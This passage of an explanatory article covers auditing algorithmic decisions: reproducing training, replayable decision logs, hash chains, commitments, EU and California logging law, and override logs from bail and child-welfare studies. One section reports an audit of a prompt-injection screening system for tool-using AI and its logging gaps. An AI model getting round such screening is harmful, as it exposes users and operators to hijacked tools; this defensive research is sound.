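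An auditor can also use retraining to look for a fairer model. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that algorithms can produce a range of rankings with different effects on a disadvantaged group, and can measure how much each one reduces performance. A court could then see how much performance the lender would lose by refusing fewer women. In the invented example it would lose none, which would make the lender's choice hard to defend.

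### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

The lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so those people can't appear in its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say it has received little systematic study.

Suppose 1,000 people with two missed payments applied for loans. Loan officers read their covering letters and approved the 100 applicants with the most convincing ones, of whom 10 defaulted. The letters were not in the data. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk of default for people with two missed payments at about 10%, although 30% of the 1,000 might have defaulted if all had received loans.

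Retraining can't correct this, because the auditor's model will learn the same 10%. The figure will also appear to hold for the test borrowers, since they too got their loans from officers who had read the letters.

The error can also disadvantage a particular group. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. If interviews help predict later performance, a model trained on the people he hired will underrate women, because it has no data on the women he turned away.

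The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This costs money because some will default, but it provides outcomes that no officer or model has filtered. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for natural experiments instead. If the lender happened to assign applications to officers at random, and some officers were more lenient, an auditor could study the borrowers whom a stricter officer would have refused.

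Rotterdam already had something similar in its random checks. An auditor can use such cases only if the training record marks them as random. The lender still needs random cases after a model takes over from the officers, because the model's refusals then determine which outcomes the lender can observe.

### Why the same records can produce a different model

An auditor could try to prove that the record is genuine by running the recorded program on the recorded data and checking that it produces exactly the deployed model's parameters. For the lender's four-parameter formula, the parameters should nearly match, because there is normally one best fit to the data and any sound program will get very close to it.

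Larger models are harder to reproduce. Training a neural network usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, using a few training cases at a time in random order. A different start or order generally leads to different parameters, often with similar accuracy. The firm can remove much of this variation by recording and reusing the seed, the starting value for the program's random choices.

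Even with the same seed, rounding can make two training runs differ. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A chip that splits a long sum among thousands of small processors may not add the parts in the same order every time. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but training repeats such sums an enormous number of times and each step builds on the last, so the differences can grow.

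Auditors of large models therefore usually have to accept a close match, and someone must decide how close it has to be. Even a difference of one and a half percentage points would have taken the loan applicant's score from 21% to below the 20% threshold.

### Proofs of training

A firm could mislead an auditor by training its model on one dataset and handing over another. Digital fingerprints of the data and the model would reveal a later swap, but they do not show that the model was trained on that data. A proof of training is meant to show this.

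One way to check the training record is to repeat samples of the training. During training, the firm saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records the random seed and the cases used in each interval. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

An auditor's chance of catching fraud depends on how much of the training the firm faked and how much the auditor repeats. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the firm faked 10. An auditor who repeats 100 of them has about a 35% chance of missing all 10 (roughly 0.9 to the power of 10). Repeating 300 lowers that to about 3%. But if the firm faked only one stretch, an auditor who repeats 300 will miss it 70% of the time. It makes sense to always include the last stretch, because a dishonest firm would gain the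 most from an adjustment made late in training.

These checks take a lot of computing and storage for large models. Repeating 300 of 1,000 stretches takes about 30% of the original training's computing. For a model with a billion parameters of two bytes each, every saved copy occupies 2 gigabytes and all 1,000 occupy 2 terabytes, not counting the training data. The auditor also has to allow for rounding, and a dishonest firm could use that allowance to push the parameters slightly in the direction it wants during each stretch.

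A cryptographic proof could avoid both the repetition and the disclosure. The firm would prove that it had carried out every training step correctly on data with a given fingerprint, and the auditor could verify the proof without seeing the data or the parameters. This would help in a case like Amsterdam's, where the law kept the applications private. Proving how a model was trained is a bigger task than the 2025 method for secret credit models performs, since that method proves only that a finished model produced a particular score. Training consists of a huge number of such calculations, and proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. The approach is therefore hardest to use on large models, which also take the most computing to retrain.

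An auditor with lawful access to the data hardly needs a proof of training for models like Rotterdam's or Amsterdam's, since an ordinary computer could probably repeat the whole training. A proof also wouldn't show whether the firm chose its data well or how many other datasets it tried first. For Rotterdam, a valid proof would have confirmed that the city trained its model on data that included 52 people under 27, but not whether that was enough.

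## Logging decisions so that they can be replayed

A training record can show how the lender built its model, but not what happened to a particular applicant. An auditor needs a decision log for that, which is the stored record of each decision. The main way to test a log is replay, which means running a logged case through the same system again and checking that it produces the same decision.

Replay works only if the log holds everything that affected the result. In symbols, a decision d is

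d = f(x, m, s, c, r)

Here x is the input and m is the version of the model. The stored state s is anything the system carries over from earlier cases. The settings c include the threshold, r is any random draw, and f is the software that combines them. If a firm logs all five and keeps the software and the model, an auditor can recompute d.

### One log entry

The loan system described so far has no stored state and makes no random draws, so suppose the lender adds two rules. Once it has lent $2 million in a day, it lowers its threshold from 20% to 15% until midnight. To find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, it also approves 2% of them at random. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and a number below 0.02 turns a refusal into an approval. The entry for the woman in the opening example might then look like this:

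| Field | Symbol | Logged value |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | | 4,118; 3 March, 14:32:07 |
| Inputs | x | income 40, debt share 0.35, missed payments 1 |
| Model | m | version 12 |
| Stored state | s | $1.4 million lent so far that day |
| Settings | c | threshold 20%, or 15% after $2 million; random approvals 2% |
| Random draw | r | 0.63 |
| Score | | 21.4% |
| Recommendation | d | refuse |

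To replay the entry, the auditor loads version 12 and puts the three inputs into the formula. This gives z = −1.3 and a score of 21.4%. The lender had lent less than $2 million, so the threshold was 20% and she was above it. Her draw of 0.63 was not below 0.02, so the refusal stood. Both the score and the recommendation match the log. (The loan officer's later approval needs an entry of its own.)

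The auditor should compare the scores as well as the recommendations. Because there are only two possible recommendations, even the wrong version of the model will match the log for most applicants, but it is very unlikely to reproduce thousands of scores to several decimal places.

An entry like this takes up less than a kilobyte, so a million fit into a gigabyte. Storage is a bigger problem for systems that process video or long documents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a scheme with three levels of detail, from entries that hold only the required fields to entries that hold the whole context. This saves space, but an applicant may challenge a decision for which the firm kept only a basic entry.

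### What an auditor loses with each field

Without the inputs, the auditor can't recompute the score or check how the missed payment changed it. The lender's customer database is a poor substitute, because the bank has probably corrected its mistake by the time of the audit, and the database would then show no missed payments. A replay from the corrected database would give a score of 13% and a recommendation to approve, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system had broken its own rule.

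Without the model version, the auditor doesn't know which parameters to load. The January model from the earlier example gives missed payments less weight, so it scores her at 19.8% and recommends approval. A version number is enough only if the parameters behind it never change.

The stored state matters more for other applicants. Suppose a man with a score of 17% applied that evening and the system recommended refusal. The recommendation was correct only if the lender had already lent $2 million that day, so the auditor can't check it without the running total.

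If the settings are missing, the auditor can't establish whether the lender applied its announced threshold. The policy document gives only the threshold the lender was supposed to use. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a firm has to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedures.

If the log omits the random draw, an auditor can't tell whether the lender approved someone with a score of 35% as part of the random sample or because that person was a friend of the manager.

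The auditor needs the original score and recommendation to compare with the replayed ones. A mismatch is often the first sign that something else is missing from the log. If the running total is missing, the auditor can use the logged times to add up the loans made earlier that day. A gap in the entry numbers reveals a deleted entry.

Even a log that replays perfectly may not contain enough information to judge a decision. Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, in a system that sends payments for review at 0.75. The payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. A replay would confirm that the system followed its rule. To decide whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment, an investigator would need to know why the firm chose it and what else the firm knew at the time.

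### Identical requests with different outcomes

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own system, CASCADE, and found that its log lacked several of these fields. CASCADE screens text for malicious instructions before the text reaches an AI program that can use outside tools. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. The researchers ran 5,000 texts through the system and recorded every decision.

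The test set included 1,120 groups of identical texts. Every copy within a group had the same logged scores, but in 13 groups the outcomes differed. In each of these, the copy with the different outcome was among the first 48 texts of the run. The system blocked 12 malicious texts early in the run but only referred them to a person when they came up again. It also allowed one harmless text early on and later referred an identical copy.

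The researchers found the explanation in the code. One component set the thresholds for each request, and it used different ones during a warm-up period of 50 requests by default. The thresholds therefore depended on the number of requests already handled, which was part of the stored state. The log contained neither this number nor the thresholds. The researchers could detect the problem from the records only because the test set happened to contain duplicates.

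The log also lacked the score that CASCADE compared with its thresholds. The system calculated that score by combining two others, one from a set of rules and one from a text's similarity to known examples, but it logged only those two. For 1,552 texts, the recorded reason for the decision was a score below the referral threshold of 0.36. For 1,030 of them, the logged similarity score was 0.36 or higher. An auditor who mistook the similarity score for the deciding score would conclude that the system had broken its own rule in two-thirds of the 1,552 cases.

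The researchers had to infer even the 0.36 threshold. The code contained four candidate values, and the installation files used 0.42, which was wrong. The software moved some similarity scores to exactly 0.05 below the threshold and others to exactly 0.02 below it. The logs contained 158 scores at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, which both point to 0.36. The researchers could not recover the threshold for blocking a text after the warm-up.

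The recorded reasons were unreliable as well. After the first 48 texts, the basic version of the system blocked 27 more, and the log recorded the same reason, a low score, for blocking them as for allowing 1,525 others. They were actually blocked by a separate filter meant to stop the AI program from revealing passwords in its replies, which the system ran on the first 100 characters of each incoming text. Of the 27 texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

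This is one run of one system, so it can't show how common such gaps are. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had the code and knew the design. An outside auditor with only the log would have found the contradictions but couldn't have explained them. A firm can avoid most of these problems by logging the exact number the software compares with a threshold, the threshold in force at the time, and the component that made the decision.

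### Replaying a language model

In another version of CASCADE, a small language model gave a second opinion on some texts. The researchers set its temperature to 0, so it picked the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random, but they did not fix a random seed. In 360 groups of identical texts, every copy went to the model, and in 23 of these groups the copies received different verdicts. Rounding is a plausible cause, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

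A log can't easily capture that kind of variation, so developers often store the model's response instead. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that does this for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. ActiveGraph computes a digital fingerprint of each complete request, including the instructions and the model's name, and saves the response under it. During a replay, it looks up the saved response instead of calling the model. In its strict mode, it also reruns the ordinary code around the model and stops at the first event that differs from the log. One demonstration, an investment research task, involved 671 events and 103 model calls. It used recorded responses throughout, and repeated runs produced identical logs.

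A replay of this kind lets an auditor establish what the model received, what it returned and what the software did next. Nakajima says that only the replay is repeatable, and that a new run of the agent may produce a different result. If the logged answer was one that the model gives once in a hundred attempts, the replay would still reproduce it every time.

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read covering letters, and the model recommends refusing an applicant. Replaying the stored response reproduces that recommendation exactly. The auditor then sends the same letter to the same model 100 times and gets 60 refusals and 40 approvals. The log is accurate, but it doesn't show that the recommendation depended partly on chance. The auditor could discover this only by running the model again.

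To replay a decision, the auditor needs access to the same model. A lender that rents the model from another company may be unable to provide this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in hiring. A company that builds a recruitment system on someone else's model is responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act, but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the supplier. Even if it logs every request and response, it may not know whether the supplier has changed the model between requests. When signing the contract, the company should settle what the supplier will disclose.

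### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields that a log must contain, so it doesn't specifically require a lender to record the score, the threshold or the random draw. But logs for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

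Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers are the organisations that use it. The lender in the example built its own system and uses it, so it has both duties. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

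These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved their start date for systems used in credit assessment and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include all three logging provisions. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

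A technical standard could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. That year, Buscemi and colleagues described the wider European work on standards for the Act as unfinished. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Many companies will therefore probably log whatever the final standard lists and little more.

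California rules that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep the data from automated employment decisions for much longer, at least four years. The difference matters because discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions over a long period. A European job applicant who learns of a suspicious pattern a year after her rejection may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

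### When a log can't settle a legal question

A firm can comply with Article 12 and still have a log that is useless in a dispute. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues this for yes-or-no questions about particular events. To answer such a question, a record must classify the events in legal terms and include the relationship between them that the answer depends on.

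Janssen's main example has two AI agents at one company. The first is allowed to read confidential files about a planned deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that the first agent read a file and that the second later sent a message, both with permission. The company broke the rules only if information from the file ended up in the message. An auditor can't tell whether this happened from a log that lists only the actions, their times and whether the system permitted them. The log would also have to mark the file as confidential and record where the contents of the message came from.

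The same problem can arise with the loan if a court asks whether anyone could have stopped the refusal before it took effect. The log shows a recommendation at 14:32 and a letter to the applicant at 14:33. It doesn't show whether an officer with the authority to intervene was on duty, or whether one minute was long enough to do so.

The argument is close to true by definition, since nobody can derive a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. Its practical importance depends on how often the missing information exists somewhere else. A staff rota and a list of who may approve loans might answer the court's question. The flow of information between two AI agents is harder to reconstruct, because it was probably not recorded anywhere else. Janssen proposes an experiment in which three groups of experts would try to answer such questions from increasingly detailed records, but reports no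 results. The argument also leaves out discrimination, which usually depends on a pattern across many decisions.

### Detecting changes to a log

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has edited the log since the events it describes. Buscemi and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among the things to check when assessing human oversight under the AI Act.

The usual method relies on a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short number, its digital fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes a new value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

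h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

As a toy example, let H multiply the previous value by 31, add the new record and keep the last four digits. Start from 1000 and log three scores in tenths of a percent: 214, 87 and 163. The chain is 1214, 7721, 9514. Suppose someone later changes the first score from 214 to 194, to make a refused applicant look like one who should have passed. The chain becomes 1194, 7101, 0294. The last value is different although the last record is the same, so anyone who wrote down 9514 can detect the change.

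A forger could easily defeat the toy function by adjusting another record until the last four digits matched. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a number with 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result.

A hash chain alone does not stop the lender from cheating. The lender holds all the records, so it can change one and recompute every later value. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest value to someone outside the company, such as the regulator. If it does this every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries but not the previous day's.

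### Commitments

A plain fingerprint can reveal the record behind it. Suppose the lender publishes a fingerprint of each applicant's three inputs. If incomes run from 1 to 200 thousand dollars, debt shares from 0 to 100% and missed payments from 0 to 10, there are 200 × 101 × 11 = 222,200 possible combinations. A laptop can compute every combination's fingerprint almost instantly and find the one that matches.

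The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the inputs before it computes the fingerprint. This is one form of cryptographic commitment. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read or swap the contents, but the lender can later open the envelope by revealing the document and an opening key, here the random number. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a government agency publish a commitment to its decision rule, in a newspaper for example, before it knows whom the rule will affect. A court could later order the agency to reveal the rule, and could then check that it had not changed.

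The agency could still destroy the key or refuse to hand it over. The court would then know the agency had done something wrong, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues note that the court could assume the worst about the missing file, much as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Commitments can also stop a lender from repeating a random draw until it gets a result it likes. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating the draw from several numbers, including a secret number the lender committed to long before, a number the applicant writes on the form, and an identifier such as her social security number. The lender then can't choose the result. If the software takes all its draws in sequence from a single seed, the lender could process applications in an order that gives its favourites the best draws, so it may have to commit to the order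 as well.

### Proving that the committed model made the decision

Opening a commitment reveals its contents, which may include a trade secret or a person's finances. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The lender makes three commitments, A to the model and its rules, B to the applicant's inputs and C to the decision. It then proves that applying A to B gives C, and the regulator can verify the proof without opening any of the three. If A is the same for every applicant, the regulator also knows that the lender applied the same rules to all of them. Kroll and colleagues add that a lender could use this method to prove that a different gender would not have changed an applicant's credit score.

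The amount of computing a proof takes depends mainly on the size of the calculation, because the proof has to cover all the arithmetic. The loan formula takes only about ten steps, and the lender can shorten it further. A score is above 20% exactly when z is above ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.386. The lender can therefore leave out the exponential and prove only that the applicant's z of −1.3 is above that number, which takes little computing.

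Language models are at the other extreme. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes, so a lender would probably spend far more on producing the proof than on generating the answer.

The lender doesn't have to prove every decision, though. It has to make a commitment at the time of each decision, but this takes almost no computation. It can produce the proofs later, for a random sample or for the decisions that people challenge, provided it has kept the files.

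None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the lender wrote it. The applicant's missed payment was the bank's own mistake, so the entry was wrong from the start. A proof would still correctly confirm that version 12 gives someone with one missed payment a score of 21.4%, and the hash chain would show that nobody had edited the entry since.

They can't show that the log is complete either. A clerk could run an application with the logging switched off, or try several different incomes and log only the last attempt. The auditor has to look for evidence outside the log, for example by comparing the number of entries with the number of decision letters the lender sent.

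Applicants can help with this if they receive something to check. Kroll and colleagues mention giving people the proofs along with their results. The lender could also send each applicant the commitment to her entry as a receipt, with the inputs and the opening key, so that she could check that her entry was in the log and its contents were right. The woman in the example would have spotted the missed payment at once.

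### Privacy and deletion

Replaying a decision requires the applicant's income, debts and payment history, so a log detailed enough for audits also holds sensitive information about everyone who applied. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could expose personal details and that law enforcement or surveillance programmes may want access. They recommend encrypting the records, strictly limiting who can open them, and recording everyone who does.

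Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that EU data protection law still applies, with a few exceptions, to personal data processed under the Act, including personal data in logs. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows firms to keep personal data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A lender may find it hard to justify keeping its full log for ten years in case an auditor asks for it.

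Tests for discrimination need still more data. The loan formula uses neither race nor sex, so the lender has no reason to log them. An auditor can replay every decision without them, but can't compare refusal rates between groups. The GDPR forbids firms to process data on ethnic origin, religion and health, among other things, unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't cover data on sex, so a European lender can test for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

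The Digital Omnibus has eased this conflict somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with replay. Under the GDPR, people can ask a firm to erase their data. The firm can refuse in some circumstances, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim or the law requires it to keep them. After the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period, the firm may no longer have such a reason. Most borrowers who default do so later than that, so the lender may have to delete some inputs before anyone can tell whether the scores were accurate.

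Deleting a record can also damage the hash chain, because nobody can recompute h(i) without record i. The lender can avoid this by building the chain from commitments to the records instead of the records themselves. When it has to erase an applicant's data, it deletes her record and the opening key, a random number used to make the commitment, but keeps the commitment. Auditors can still verify the chain, but nobody can use the commitment to test guesses about her income without the deleted key.

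An auditor can then confirm that entry 4,118 existed but can't replay it. The lender could ask an independent auditor to replay each entry before deleting it, and keep only a signed statement that the results matched. Later auditors would have to trust that statement. They also couldn't answer new questions about the case, such as what the woman would have scored without the missed payment.

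## Recording when people override the model

The system recommended refusing the loan applicant, but the lender paid out the loan. To find out why, an auditor needs an override log, the stored record of each case in which a person departed from the model's recommendation. The loan officer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Logged value |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 4,131; 3 March, 15:10:44 |
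| Recommendation under review | entry 4,118 |
| Officer | no. 17, may approve loans up to $20,000 |
| Recommendation as displayed | "Refuse: risk 21%" |
| Documents opened | application form, covering letter, payment history |
| Final decision | approve |
| Reason | missed payment was the bank's own error; see payment history, 9 January |
| Time taken | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| Later outcome | blank until she repays or defaults |

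The entry records the recommendation as displayed because a fault between the model and the screen could show the officer a different score from the one in the decision log. It also lists the documents she opened, because she may have information that the model wasn't given, in this case from the covering letter. She may not have read every document she opened.

The reason recorded for an override should refer to something an auditor can check, such as the payment history for 9 January, rather than an impression like "applicant seems reliable". It should also show whether the officer disagrees about the applicant or about the policy. An officer who approves people at 22% because she finds the 20% threshold too strict has not found a mistake in any score. The lender should respond to her overrides by reconsidering the threshold, and to the bank's error by correcting the data.

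Janssen asks whether anyone could have stopped a decision, and the officer's approval limit and the times help to answer this. If the refusal letter went out at 14:33, an officer who opened the file at 15:04 could only reverse a refusal that the applicant had already received.

If an officer refuses someone whom the model would have approved, the outcome field stays blank for good.

### Why agreements belong in the log

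An auditor can learn little from records of overrides alone. Suppose officers reversed 50 refusals after reading letters that explained a missed payment, and 40 of the 50 applicants were men. If 80 men and 20 women had sent such letters, the officers helped half of each group. If 80 men and 80 women had sent them, the officers helped half of the men and one in eight of the women. The auditor can tell which happened only if the firm also recorded the cases in which officers agreed with the model.

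Agreements also include every case where an officer accepted a wrong recommendation. If an officer approves whatever the model recommends, a log that records only overrides will contain nothing about her.

When an officer agrees with the model, the software can automatically record most of the details, including the displayed score, the documents opened and the time taken, but the officer's reason is harder to record. If officers have to write a reason only when they override the model, some will agree with it to save time. The lender could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

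### Child-welfare screeners shown wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether experienced staff notice a model's mistakes. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score the risk in each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigation.

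After the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Most of the displayed scores in their data on 11,802 reports were correct or close to it.

Workers sent 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, for investigation. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

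These results are encouraging, but workers still followed most of the mistaken labels. Some of the families given those labels may have needed an investigation anyway, since the corrected score is also only a prediction. Having to get a supervisor's approval probably discouraged some workers from overriding the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the workers' performance. The workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the model had received zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation and ask whether staff hired after the launch would do the same.

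The researchers could not recreate the fault afterwards, so they could not calculate what the screen would have shown for any other report. They could study the mistakes only because the displayed scores had survived.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge soon after an arrest and reads out the facts of the case. By early 2011, the officer also passed on a risk level of low, moderate or high from a points checklist. On 8 June 2011, a state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

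Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could isolate the effect of the recommendation because the checklist stayed the same. She used more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Her comparison group was high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, from a starting level of 31%. Judges therefore still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

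The increase was 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher risk scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail if every judge had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Albright found that most of the difference came from which judges followed the recommendation. An auditor who saw only these figures might conclude instead that individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. Judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of both races. When Albright allowed for each judge's habits, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The consequences for Black defendants across the state were the same under both explanations,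 but the remedy would be different. An override log therefore needs to identify the person who decided and the office where they work.

Albright argues that judges responded to a recommendation that told them nothing new about risk because it protected them. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. An agreement in the log may therefore mean that the judge thought the recommendation was right, or only that following it was safer for the judge. For defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, Albright now estimates the increase in release without money bail at 30–40%, down from 50% in the 2024 version.

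The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits, and that nobody checked how they used the scores.

### Whether judges' overrides improved decisions

The Kentucky study measured only how often judges followed the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges were right to override the algorithm, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release or detention, and the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

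A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release fewer people in general, which is a disagreement about policy. To exclude that difference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. The researchers would compare this with the rate if she had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 12 of those 80 would have missed court or been arrested again, the algorithm's rate is 15%, and her choices added five percentage points.

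The judge detained some of those 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released 85% of the defendants below a given score, and others released 90% or 95%. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct across these judges to estimate the rate if a judge had released all the defendants below that score.

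Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another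 defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An auditor could look for that pattern in a log that records the order of a judge's cases.

The study assumes that judges pursued only the goals the law allowed, although the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The researchers also had unusually good records. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the researchers obtained copies, so they knew most of what each judge had seen. Even so, they considered most of their estimates too imprecise to grade individual judges, who averaged about 610 cases each. A lender whose officers each review a few hundred files a year is unlikely to get more precise estimates.

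In Allegheny County, hotline workers had a second source of facts and caught some of the errors caused by a fault in the model's inputs. In the bail study, most judges replaced a reasonable forecast with their own and made decisions worse. Officers who check whether the inputs are true may therefore be more useful than officers who reconsider the risk.

### What a 5% override rate means

Suppose a regulator learns that a lender's officers reviewed 1,000 recommendations and overrode 50. The lender says that the 5% rate shows that its model is accurate. A critic says that it shows that the officers aren't paying attention. Both explanations fit the figure, as this invented example shows:

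| | Accurate model, attentive officers | Poor model, inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 225 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 45 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 180 |

A higher override rate is no easier to interpret, because it could come from a poor model or from officers who don't trust a good one. Changes in the rate can mislead too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed in the meantime.

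The time officers take can help show whether they reviewed an application before accepting the model's recommendation. If they accept most recommendations within five seconds, they can't have read most of the covering letters. But a six-minute gap between opening a file and deciding doesn't prove that an officer spent that time reading, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

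### Planting known errors

The regulator can tell the two explanations apart by adding cases whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it adds 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the officers' normal work. Attentive officers like those in the first column would override about 90 of them, and inattentive officers like those in the second would override about 20.

The result also helps estimate how many real errors the officers missed. An expert rechecks the 50 genuine overrides and finds that 45 were justified. If officers catch 90% of errors, there were about 50 errors in total (45 / 0.9) and they missed about 5. If they catch 20%, there were about 225 (45 / 0.2) and they missed about 180.

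The regulator should plant errors that copy mistakes the system has made, such as the zeros in Allegheny County or the bank's wrongly recorded missed payment. If it plants an income of $40 million, nearly every officer will notice, and the test will overstate how many real errors officers catch. It should also plant some files with correct recommendations, to find out how often officers override those.

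With 100 planted files, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the whole office but not individual officers. If ten officers each receive ten files, an officer who normally catches 90% of errors has about a one in four chance of missing at least two.

At six minutes each, 100 files take ten hours of officers' time, and an expert must also prepare the files and verify the correct answers. The lender has to intercept the planted files before any decision takes effect, which is easy with invented applicants but not with real ones, because they would have to wait. Officers who find repeated errors may also start to distrust the model when it is right. They may be more careful than usual if the lender warns them about the test, and may resent the test if it doesn't.

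The test would be unethical for some decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues say nobody could ethically run a randomised trial of wrong scores on real child-welfare reports. They instead studied an accidental fault that was discovered later. Any firm that logs what its staff saw can study its own faults in the same way. A lender can also give officers closed files whose outcomes it already knows, or have a second officer review a random sample of cases where the first officer agreed with the model, without seeing the model's recommendation. These alternatives harm no applicants. But officers may behave differently when they know a file is closed, and the second officer may share the first one's blind spots.

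Whichever method the lender uses, it must mark the test cases in its logs. Otherwise they will distort the override rate and could end up in the training data.

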